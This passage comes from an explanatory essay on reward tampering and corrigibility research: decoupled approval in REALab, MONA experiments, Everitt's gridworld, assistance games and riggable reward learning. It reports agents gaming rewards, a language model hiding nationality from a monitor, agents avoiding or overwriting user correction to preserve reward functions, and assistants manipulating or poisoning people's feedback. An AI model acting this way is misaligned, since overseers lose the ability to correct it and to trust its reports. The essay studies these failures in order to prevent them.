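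The approval agent behaved less consistently. It gathered apples until its route took it past a register, threw the register to get a high reading, and went back to the apples. It maximised only the next judgement, so it had no reason to seek out distant blocks or to leave an adjacent one alone. Decoupling removed most of this tampering, cutting the rate from 18% to 6%. Tampering rates for these agents varied by less than 3% between seeds, so the fall is unlikely to be noise. The returns of 13.4 and 13.7 are too close to show a difference, because returns varied by up to a point between seeds. With Q-learning, another standard training method, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12% and raised the return from 9.5 to 11.9.

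The fall from 78% to 18% cannot all be credited to short-sightedness, because the approval agents also learned from a provider that had already mastered the task, while the standard agent had to discover the value of the large apple for itself. The yes-or-no measure of tampering also omits some information, since an episode in which every reading was 9 points too high would count as clean.

### Why the corruption cancels

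Decoupled approval changes one step of training. An ordinary approval agent takes an action and receives the recorded approval of that action. A decoupled agent draws two actions independently from its policy, takes one, and asks the provider about the other. The answer changes only how likely the policy is to choose the action the agent asked about.

In an example adapted from Uesato and colleagues, an agent can either collect an apple or move the block. Collecting the apple earns an approval of 1. Moving the block earns an approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever the register records at that step. An ordinary approval agent learns to move the block, because the register records 10 for that action and only 1 for collecting the apple.

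Let $p$ be the probability that the decoupled agent's policy moves the block.

| Action asked about | Recorded if the agent collects | Recorded if the agent moves the block | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | 1 | 11 | $1+10p$ |
| Moving the block | 0 | 10 | $10p$ |

The agent still sometimes moves the block, and its recorded approval is too high when it does. But the extra 10 is just as likely to be added when the question is about collecting as when it is about moving the block, so collecting stays ahead by 1 for every value of $p$.

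The general proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount whatever the agent asks. If the agent asks about action $k$ in state $s$ and the world then moves to state $s'$, the recorded approval is $\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}$, where $\delta$ is the true approval and $c_{s'}$ is the corruption in the new state. A policy gradient algorithm then shifts the policy's parameters $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

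$$\big(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction that makes the policy $\pi_\theta$ more likely to choose $k$. The new state depends on the action the agent took, and the agent drew $k$ independently of that action, so the average update splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb E[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

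The final factor equals $\sum_k \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k\mid s)$, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The remaining update is the one the agent would have received from honest feedback.

In the two-action world, suppose a single parameter sets $p$ through a logistic curve. With decoupling, the average update to the parameter is proportional to $-p(1-p)$, which always makes moving the block less likely. Without decoupling, it is proportional to $9p(1-p)$, which always makes moving the block more likely.

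The cancellation holds only on average. On a single step, the agent may ask about moving the block while it is moving the block, receive a 10, and reinforce the wrong action. If the true difference is 1 and the corruption is 10, the agent needs many steps to distinguish the right preference from the noise.

Uesato and colleagues explain decoupling by comparing it with a safer but impractical scheme, in which the agent describes each proposed action to a person and waits for a score before acting. The score comes before the action, so the action can't corrupt it. Decoupling has a similar effect without the waiting, but it makes the person's job harder, because she has to judge actions that the agent never takes and imagine where they would have led.

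Q-learning needs an extra correction because its running estimate for each action combines answers it received at different points in training. For example, the policy might move the block with probability 0.9 for half of training and 0.1 for the other half.

| Action asked about | Average while $p=0.9$ | Average while $p=0.1$ | Average over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | 10 | 2 | 2.8 |
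| Moving the block | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |

Collecting is ahead by 1 in each half but far behind overall. In the half when the agent moved the block most often, it also asked mostly about moving it, so those answers contain most of the corruption. The correction gives more weight to answers about actions the agent rarely asked about, so that both halves count equally. Collecting then leads by 6 to 5. Uesato and colleagues ran the two-action world 100 times with different starting estimates. With the correction, the agent preferred collecting for more than 80% of training in 98% of runs. It did so in 15% of runs without the correction and in none without decoupling.

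### When tampering raises only its own approval

The proof fails if the corruption depends on the question. Suppose moving the block still adds 10, but only to the recorded approval of moving the block. A question about collecting returns 1 whatever the agent does. A question about moving the block returns 10 if the agent is moving it at the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of $10p$. The agent therefore compares 1 with $10p$.

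If $p$ is below 0.1, the agent learns to collect and stops tampering. Above 0.1, each update makes tampering more likely, which further raises its average approval. An agent that starts by choosing between the two actions at random has $p=0.5$ and will learn to tamper. One that starts with twenty equally likely actions has $p=0.05$ and will probably learn to collect. The threshold depends on how much tampering adds. If it added 100 instead of 10, the agent would learn to tamper at any $p$ above roughly 0.01.

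Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect decoupling will still help if the agent is unlikely enough to choose these actions, but they leave the proof to future work.

People can respond to an assistant in both ways. If the assistant puts a user in a good mood and she rates everything one star higher, the extra star cancels out, unless some ratings were already at the maximum. Persuasion is usually more selective. If the assistant convinces her that a good assistant provides reassurance, she will think more highly of being reassured, but her opinion of accurate warnings may not change. Asking her about an action the assistant didn't take doesn't avoid this problem, because she will apply her new belief to any question about reassurance.

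The effect of persuasion may also last for months. In the two-action world, the block adds its 10 for a single step, so $p$ is both the probability of tampering and the probability that the feedback is currently corrupt. But if the assistant makes its case in only 1% of conversations and the effect lasts for 50 conversations, the user is under its influence in about 40% of conversations. The comparison is then roughly 1 with 4, even though the probability of the action is far below the threshold. The base block has lasting effects too, but it shifts all readings by the same amount, so decoupling can deal with it.

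### What the blocks leave out

Kumar and colleagues judge that avoiding tampering is no harder in REALab than in the real world, though they admit this is subjective. They recommend the platform as a unit test. Designers should be very wary of deploying an algorithm that tampers in REALab, but passing the test is weaker evidence, because the real world offers many more ways to tamper.

One limitation is that the blocks have little to do with the task, so an agent can collect apples without ever learning that the registers exist. In several experiments the researchers had to adjust the distance between the registers and the apples, because agents that started too far away never discovered tampering. The tampering rates therefore depend partly on where the blocks were placed. A personal assistant, by contrast, has to predict how its user will react in order to do its job, and it can use the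 same predictions to influence her.

The two-block register also stores only one number, while some learning algorithms need the provider to send something much larger, such as a complete reward function. An agent can corrupt this register for a step or shift it by a constant, but it can't permanently raise the feedback for particular actions. This matters a good deal for the Unlock Door results, because lasting, selective corruption is the greatest threat to decoupled approval. Uesato and colleagues note that their assumption does not strictly hold in REALab either, so the experiment tests the method slightly outside the conditions its proof covers, but it still provides little evidence about a user whom the agent has persuaded.

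Their provider also judged every action accurately, and training ran for roughly 100 million steps, far more than any person could rate. Uesato and colleagues cite other approval-based systems that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so the method may need far less feedback than they used. Their experiments don't address whether a person's approval would be accurate enough.

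### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, returns to the part of this approach that had reduced tampering even without decoupling. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, targets reward hacking that takes several steps to earn reward. The term "reward hacking" covers both gaming and tampering.

At each step $i$ the agent in state $s_i$ receives the ordinary reward $r^I$ and an approval $r^A$, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. Training maximises only the sum for the current step:

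$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \big(r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)\big)$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the expected rewards of all later steps. Under MONA, the agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer approved of each step. A step that makes sense only as preparation for a trick earns no approval, even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick, so training gives the agent no incentive to take it.

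Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a small grid called Camera Dropbox. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. If it first blocks the camera's view with a box, the episode continues and the agent can score twice.

If the honest route takes 10 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 25 (invented numbers), the total rewards are 0.90 and 1.75, so an agent that adds up reward over the whole episode will block the camera. For an agent trained with MONA, the push that blocks the camera reduces the reward by 0.01 and gets little approval, and the second box comes too late to count. In the experiments, the MONA agent did not learn to block the camera, whereas agents that optimised over enough future steps did. The approval came from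 a policy that already did the task honestly. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to succeed at all, but even with a lot of noise they could find a horizon at which it did the task well without blocking the camera.

They ran two further experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In one, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its own summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers made up the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor penalised almost nothing. The model had come to write more doubtful summaries for some nationalities than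 for others, even when the finances were identical. Its results became much worse when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its results.

The monitor may not have caused the concealment, though. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still hid it. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

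In the other experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced correct but trivial tests and poor code that passed them. MONA produced lower recorded scores, but its code did better on tests the model had not written.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA the agent no longer gains by controlling later states and rewards, but it still gains by controlling the approval for the current step, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. This fits the behaviour of the approval agent in REALab, which ignored distant blocks and threw the ones within reach. MONA doesn't prevent sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they want to hear, because sycophancy can succeed within a single reply.

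### Approval that depends on what happened

Farquhar and colleagues found that trying to improve the overseer's approval by showing her the results of an action before she judges it can bring the problem back. In the loan experiment, they replaced the approval of the summary with the quality of the decision that a frozen model made after reading it in a trial run. The model in training learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model detected it.

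They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer and not on its consequences. Consequences matter to the boundary because the agent's actions can influence the provider's judgement through them. They rank ways of constructing approval by how much of this influence each allows. The safest is for the overseer to imagine finishing the task herself and ask whether the action would help. At the other extreme, she watches the whole episode and passes on its final reward, which is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

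There is a serious argument for showing outcomes to overseers. Liang and colleagues (2025) propose showing simulated ones because people who judge a reply on first impressions reward sycophancy. Seeing results makes an overseer harder to fool within a step, but it also gives the agent a reason to manipulate those results. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to withhold outcomes and address single-step tricks in other ways, such as giving raters better tools.

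In most of these experiments, the approval was simple to produce or came from a policy that could already do the task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried approval that a program had to learn. Heath first checked the data that the MONA researchers had released for a neural-network agent, without retraining it. In those data, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes under ordinary reinforcement learning and in none under MONA. It did the task as intended 99.9% of the time under MONA.

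Heath then trained one classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most configurations were run only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has little opportunity to hack. Longer training might produce either a competent agent or one that blocks the camera. The method also loses some of MONA's appeal, because MONA was meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise hacking, and the second classifier needs examples of it.

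Even with a perfect overseer, an agent trained with MONA will miss good plans that she doesn't understand, because it learns only plans that she does. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that experts thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. For this reason they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought people could probably detect and correct before it did catastrophic harm. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to act mainly to understand how their evaluation was scoring them.

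## A gridworld where the agent can avoid or overwrite its user's correction

The provider in REALab knew the task from the start, and the experiments tested whether its answers reached the agent intact. Many real systems start with a flawed objective and rely on people to correct it later. If an agent already scores well on the flawed objective, a correction may reduce its reward, and training can then teach it to avoid the person who corrects it.

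Everitt and colleagues built a gridworld around this problem in their 2021 work on reward tampering. A gridworld is a small simulated world made of squares, through which the agent moves one square at a time. In this one, the agent can push rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and at every step it receives a reward for whatever lies in a goal area:

$$R_t = \theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

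The two values of $\theta$ set how much a diamond and a rock are worth. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the diamond value should be +1 and the rock value −1, but they start the wrong way round. When the agent steps on the user's square, both values become correct. Each value also has its own square, and it flips between −1 and +1 whenever the agent stands there. The user is next to the agent's starting square, on the direct route to the objects, so the agent must detour to avoid her.

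### Three policies and their rewards

The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. The table gives the reward for each step after the agent has finished moving objects, assuming the goal area has room for all three. Observed reward is calculated with the current settings, and intended reward with the correct ones.

| Policy | Rock setting | Diamond setting | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
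| Avoid the user, gather both rocks | +1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Visit the user, gather the diamond | −1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set both values to +1, gather everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

The policy the user wants has the lowest observed reward of the three. The last policy needs only one flip, because the rock setting is already +1.

That flip increases the agent's total reward only if the episode is long enough. Suppose the agent needs 15 steps to gather the rocks, or 25 to flip the diamond setting and gather everything (these numbers are invented). If we count only the steps after that, an episode of $T$ steps yields $2(T-15)$ for the rocks and $3(T-25)$ for everything, so flipping the setting yields more reward in episodes longer than 45 steps. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an optimal standard agent will set both values to +1 and collect everything. They derive this and their other conclusions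 about the gridworld for ideal agents, and leave it to later work to check that trained agents behave the same way.

### Why the grid alone does not show tampering

A video game could have the same squares as the gridworld and a switch that makes diamonds valuable when the player steps on it. A player who uses the switch and gathers everything is playing well. The game and the gridworld have the same states, moves and rewards, so they are the same Markov decision process.

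Everitt and colleagues therefore stress that a standard MDP doesn't contain enough information to identify this kind of tampering. Identifying it also requires specifying which part of the world counts as the reward function (here, the two settings) and the conditions under which the designer expected the reward function to end up right (here, that the agent doesn't walk around the user or step on the settings' squares). Reward-function tampering means influencing the reward function by making one of these conditions fail.

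Under this definition, the agent that avoids the user has tampered even though it never touched a setting. If the designer had forgotten to list walking around the user as tampering, the same agent would count as well behaved but with a badly specified objective. The survey on the magnified screen had the same difficulty, because the facts about the screen didn't determine where the feedback provider ended.

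### Causal influence diagrams

Once someone has supplied this interpretation, a causal influence diagram can show which parts of the world an agent might benefit from influencing. The diagram uses squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first can directly affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides, and its policy can depend only on those observations. The arrows never form a loop, so anything that changes over time gets a separate node for each time step.

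Take a robot that looks after a garden. It decides whether to wipe its rain gauge, then reads the gauge and decides whether to water the plants. The health of the plants is its reward. Rain affects both the gauge and the plants, and wiping affects only the gauge:

$$\text{wipe} \to \text{reading} \to \text{water} \to \text{health}$$

$$\text{rain} \to \text{reading} \qquad \text{rain} \to \text{health}$$

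An instrumental goal is a means of getting reward. Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a directed path, one that follows the arrows forwards, from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. The rain isn't on such a path, because no arrow leads to it from the robot's decisions. The gauge reading is, but it affects the plants' health only through the robot's own decision to water, so a falsely high reading would just make the robot water badly. When every path from a node to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that node is to make it more informative.

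For the gridworld, let $A_1$ be the agent's action at step 1, $S_2$ the positions of everything at step 2, $\theta_2$ the settings at step 2, and $R_2$ the reward. Two paths lead from the action to the reward:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \theta_2 \to R_2$$

The agent should earn its reward by moving objects, which is the path on the left. The path on the right runs through the settings, so tampering with them could become an instrumental goal.

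The test can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. For example, if the settings already gave the maximum reward in every state, the agent would gain nothing by changing them, even though the path would still be in the diagram. A missing arrow rules out a direct effect only if whoever drew the diagram was right to leave it out.

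### Judging the future by today's settings

A standard agent scores each future state with the settings that will be in force at that time. Schmidhuber ran into the resulting problem in 2007 while designing agents that could rewrite their own code. He proposed that an agent should score its simulated future with the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. At step $k$ the agent's objective changes as follows:

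$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\theta_t) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\theta_k)$$

This removes the path $A_1 \to \theta_2 \to R_2$. At the start of the episode, a diamond in the goal area counts as −1, and a plan to flip the diamond setting later doesn't change that.

The agent's objective still changes whenever the settings do. The agent might push rocks into the goal area for ten steps, meet the user, and then push them out again. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that account for such changes when planning from agents that ignore them.

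For an agent that takes them into account, another path through the settings remains:

$$A_1 \to \theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

The agent will choose its next action, $A_2$, using whatever settings are in force by then. If the user has corrected them, the agent will start gathering diamonds, which its current settings penalise. It therefore scores higher under its current settings if it keeps them, and Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would try to preserve their reward functions for this reason. In the gridworld, the agent avoids the user and the squares for both settings, and gathers rocks. Its intended reward is −2 per step, lower than the standard agent's −1. It no longer overwrites anything, but it still tampers, because walking around the user breaks one of the designer's conditions. This design is more useful if the settings start out right and the main danger is an accidental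 change.

Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions, the only instrumental goal this agent can have for the settings is to preserve them. The settings must be private, meaning that they affect the world only through the agent's actions. They must also be uninformative about how the world will develop. Finally, rewards must be state-based, meaning that they depend on where the rocks and diamonds are and not on what the settings will be later.

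An agent that ignores future changes plans as if today's settings would determine all its later actions. Its planning diagram has no arrow from $\theta_2$ to $A_2$, and therefore no path from later settings to its score, so it has no reason to protect the settings, flip them or avoid the user. In the gridworld, its route to the rocks crosses the user's square, the settings change, and it heads for the diamond from the next step. Its intended reward is 1 per step, and this result requires only the private and state-based assumptions.

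The agent in this example gets corrected because the user is in its way. If the designer moved her to a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go to her and would keep gathering rocks. Indifference to correction is useful when people can reach the agent, but it doesn't lead the agent to seek them out.

Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, a standard training method that learns from the action the agent actually takes next, naturally take changes into account. Q-learning, another standard method, assumes that the agent will take the action with the highest current estimate, and may naturally ignore such changes.

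### Learning what the user wants

An agent that seeks correction needs some uncertainty about its objective. In direct learning, the agent maximises reward under the user's true preferences, $\theta_*$, which it can't observe, and treats what the user tells it as evidence about them. It has no reward function that anybody can overwrite, and its actions don't affect $\theta_*$, so it can't gain by changing what counts as reward.

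Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the user wants diamonds and no rocks or rocks and no diamonds (a prior invented for this example). If it gathers both rocks without asking, its expected intended reward per step is $\tfrac12(2)+\tfrac12(-2)=0$. Gathering the diamond, or everything, also averages 0. If it asks first, it earns 1 when she wants diamonds and 2 when she wants rocks, for an average of 1.5, so it has a reason to visit her even if she is in a far corner. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a direct learning agent will visit the user as soon as possible if it knows that her update is trustworthy, and will not learn from a source it knows to be unreliable.

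The agent can still affect what the user tells it, and her answer affects its reward, much like the reading on the garden robot's gauge. If the answer affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the answer is to make it more informative. This conclusion requires versions of the same three assumptions, now applied to the user's data. An agent with this incentive can still behave unpleasantly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of one that forcefully interrogates the user about her preferences.

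The other design in this family is the counterfactual reward function. The agent maximises the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed safe policy, which the designer chooses to have little influence on the user. The diagram has two copies of the world, one for what really happens and one for what would have happened under the safe policy. Rewards depend on the objects' real positions and the settings from the hypothetical copy. This removes the path from the agent's real actions to the settings that determine its score.

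In the gridworld, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how she corrects the settings can predict that the corrected settings would reward diamonds, so it gathers the diamond. Flipping a setting in the real world doesn't help the agent.

The drawback is that the agent may ignore real corrections that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. Suppose she sees the agent scratching the floor with a diamond and tells it to stop. If it had followed the safe policy and stood beside her all day, it wouldn't have scratched the floor and she wouldn't have complained, so an agent that follows the design exactly may disregard her. The agent must also be able to learn how people make corrections, and people must make them in the same way in both worlds.

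These designs change what the agent maximises, whereas decoupled approval changes which action the provider judges. None of them alone addresses tampering with what the reward function observes, which Everitt and colleagues analyse as a separate problem with different solutions.

### When the settings are not private

The private assumption fails if anyone or anything else reacts to the agent's reward function. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. For instance, if a business partner inspects the code before signing a contract, the agent might benefit from a friendlier reward function, whatever it currently maximises. The diagram then contains the path $A_1 \to \theta_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, which goes through the partner's reaction rather than the agent's later choices.

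This can defeat even the agent that ignores future changes. Suppose we add a gate to the gridworld that lets objects into the goal area only while both settings are +1. After crossing the user's square, the agent has the correct settings and plans to bring in only the diamond, but the gate is shut. It opens the gate by flipping the rock setting to +1. Under the settings it had when it made the plan, the flip is harmless because it doesn't plan to bring in any rocks. But after the flip, it evaluates the future by the new settings, under which rocks are also worth +1. It gathers all three objects and gets an intended reward of −1, the same as the standard agent.

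### The human inside the game

The best-known version of direct learning is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, usually complete demonstrations of a task. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the cooperative version in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). It is an assistance game, like the one about building a house, so the human acts alongside the robot.

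Rohin Shah, first author of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), explained on the podcast TalkRL in 2022 why he prefers assistance to a system with one module for learning what people want and another for acting on it. His example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three need the same crust. An assistant can make the crust, ask about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie. A system that must finish learning before it acts cannot represent this plan, because the plan depends on an answer the system will only get halfway through.

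Assistance also lets a robot ask only the questions that matter for its plans. A system designed only to learn Alice's preferences might ask where she would hide if aliens arrived from Mars, because the answer is part of her reward function. An assistant can postpone that question until aliens seem likely to arrive. It can also learn while it helps, for example by noticing that Alice is collecting ingredients and fetching the mixing bowl for her. According to Shah, alternating between ten steps of learning and ten steps of acting doesn't provide these advantages, because the learning and acting modules still don't plan together. Assistance and reward learning are equivalent when all communication comes before any action.

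Most of these benefits concern usefulness, and Shah assumes an agent that finds the best policy. Finding it takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to keep a probability for every reward function Alice might have and update all of them as she acts. An early method also considered every way of assigning a human action to each possible reward function. With 5 actions and 10 reward functions, that is $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, assignments. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the human already knows the reward. In the paper's solutions to larger games, the human taught the robot through her choice of actions, and the robot interpreted those actions as teaching.

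### The assumed link between wants and actions

Whatever the cost of solving the game, the robot needs a likelihood, a formula for the probability of each human action given what the person wants. The designer has to choose this formula in advance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested deriving it from the assumption that people are Boltzmann rational, meaning that they usually choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes:

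$$P(a \mid s,\theta_*) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a;\theta_*)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a';\theta_*)}}$$

Here $Q$ is the value of action $a$ to someone with preferences $\theta_*$, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With two options and $\beta=1$, this has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula for comparing clips.

Suppose the user tells the robot to gather either diamonds or rocks, and the right instruction is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. With $\beta=1$, she gives the right one with probability $e/(e+e^{-1})\approx 0.88$. If the robot starts undecided and finds an instruction to gather rocks, it becomes 88% confident that she wants rocks. After three independent instructions to gather rocks, it is over 99% confident.

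But if the robot wrote those instructions itself by stepping on the wrong square, they would be equally likely whatever she wants, and its confidence should stay at 50%. As Everitt and colleagues point out, corrupted data needn't follow the Boltzmann formula. The instructions would mislead a robot that used the formula for all its predictions. But that robot also wouldn't foresee that stepping on the square changes the record, so it would have no reason to produce them on purpose. A robot that had learned from experience what the square does, and still read every record as the user's choice, would have a reason. There are two rocks and only one diamond, so it could expect a higher score if it came to believe that she wants rocks.

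The formula can also fail without tampering. On TalkRL, Shah applied the assumption to the food supply. An observer who judged Western governments by their spending might infer that they care a lot about feeding their own citizens and only a little about feeding anyone else. Shah thought this might be an accurate reading of their actions, but perhaps not what people would want a system to learn.

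*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) tested the assumption with simulated people who were still learning what they liked. A multi-armed bandit is a choice among several options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines. In one comparison, an assistant with the correct model of how the person learned improved the results for all four suboptimal learning strategies. An assistant that assumed the person already knew the best option, apart from occasional mistakes, could do worse than no assistant. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites work by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that biases can make people's behaviour more informative about their preferences, but that modelling the biases incorrectly can lead to poor inferences.

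A more radical response is not to infer a reward function at all. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that a slightly wrong reward function can lead an assistant to do direct harm. It develops an assistant that tries to increase a person's empowerment, roughly how much her actions affect what happens later. Such an assistant has no estimate of $\theta_*$ to corrupt, but it also can't tell which of her new options she would like.

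### Several people, each with an assistant

In an assistance game with one person and one assistant, the person's feedback mostly affects that assistant's choices. If other systems learn from the same person, her feedback is no longer private to that assistant. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) describes a hypothetical game in which two people, each with an AI assistant, want different proportions of two vaccines. Each person can state a preference, all the players observe each other's actions, and the assistants then make the vaccines. One assistant can poison the other assistant's human so that she gives no feedback.

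The poisoner's own human may have given perfectly clear and honest feedback. The poisoner has an incentive to silence the other person because doing so changes what her assistant learns, and so which vaccines it makes. In the diagram, the path goes through another agent's decision, so the rule about the garden robot's gauge doesn't apply.

Ward proposes that designers give each assistant a shared value prior, an assumption that all people want similar things. The other person's statement then contains information about what the assistant's own human wants, and poisoning her would destroy that information. The assistant will leave her alone if the information is worth more than the influence it would gain by poisoning her.

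Ward lists several weaknesses, including the possibility that the assumption is false and that an assistant might interrogate the other person to extract information. In a comment on the post, Shah objected that the protection is at best temporary, because once the assistant has learned all it can about its own human's preferences, other people's statements are no longer useful to it and manipulation becomes advantageous again. Ward agreed that this was a problem and suggested keeping the assistant uncertain for longer, for example by modelling preferences as changing over time. The uncertainty might not last long in the vaccine game, where people can state what they want.

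Ward also proves that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way, and doesn't care which people behave in which way, an observer can learn nothing about the person's preferences from her behaviour. He adds that this holds even if no manipulation takes place, as long as the observer can't tell whether it has. That seems too strong, because an observer who thinks manipulation is merely possible can still treat the person's behaviour as weak evidence.

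### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their objective while pursuing it. Its example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to do well in, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1.

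A learning process is uninfluenceable if it amounts to finding out a fact that the world has already settled. Formally, there must be a fixed rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible world $\mu$. After a history $h$ of actions and observations, the probability of reward function $R$ must then be

$$P(R\mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R\mid \eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The agent's actions may affect how much it learns about $\mu$, but not what $\eta$ assigns to each world. Unriggability is a weaker condition. A process is unriggable if the average reward function the agent expects to learn is the same whatever policy it follows, and riggable otherwise.

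Which of these terms applies to the child depends on what the parents might say. If the parents are certain to agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", then asking either of them reveals the same fact, so the process is uninfluenceable.

Now suppose the parents' answers are independent and each parent has an even chance of saying "banker". The child's choice of parent then makes no difference on average, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child learns the banker reward function by asking her and the doctor reward function by asking him, and no fixed rule can give both answers for the same world.

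If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask.

To show how badly this can go, Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career is right.

| | Banker reward | Doctor reward | Reward function learned | Reward the child counts |
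|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father earns 1 point more than asking the mother under both reward functions. The child asks the mother anyway because it compares the 9 in one row with the 1 in the other, although those numbers come from different reward functions. By steering what it learns, the child is certain to lose reward whichever reward function it has.

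Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does this if it acts optimally. An agent with a riggable process doesn't always do it, but every riggable process has some relabelling of the candidate reward functions under which the optimal policy does. The relabelling changes which reward functions the agent might learn, but not the structure of the learning process.

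An unriggable process can still give an agent bad incentives. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward function rewards a win by its own side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. White and black wins are still equally likely to be the target, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

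### Asking for an answer that the agent already knows

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small gridworld version of the career example. Money lies one square north of the start and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. The agent loses 0.1 reward for each move. The standard agent learns from whichever parent it asks first, and if it asks neither, it gives the two careers equal weight. The counterfactual agent uses the answer it would have received under a default policy of going straight to the mother. The researchers treated her answer as correct.

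| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its own score | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, all equally likely | Asks the father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

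In the top row, the standard agent can predict the mother's answer but has to walk over and hear it before it counts. Doing so is another certain loss, because going straight to the money would be better under both reward functions. In the middle row, the agent can predict that both parents will say "doctor", so it avoids them, much as the rock gatherer avoids its user. In the bottom row, it asks the father because he is closer.

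The figure of 2.45 depends on whose answer counts as correct. If the researchers had chosen the father's answer, the standard agent's true reward in the bottom row would have been 5.2. The counterfactual method requires someone to make this choice, which can't come from the learning process.

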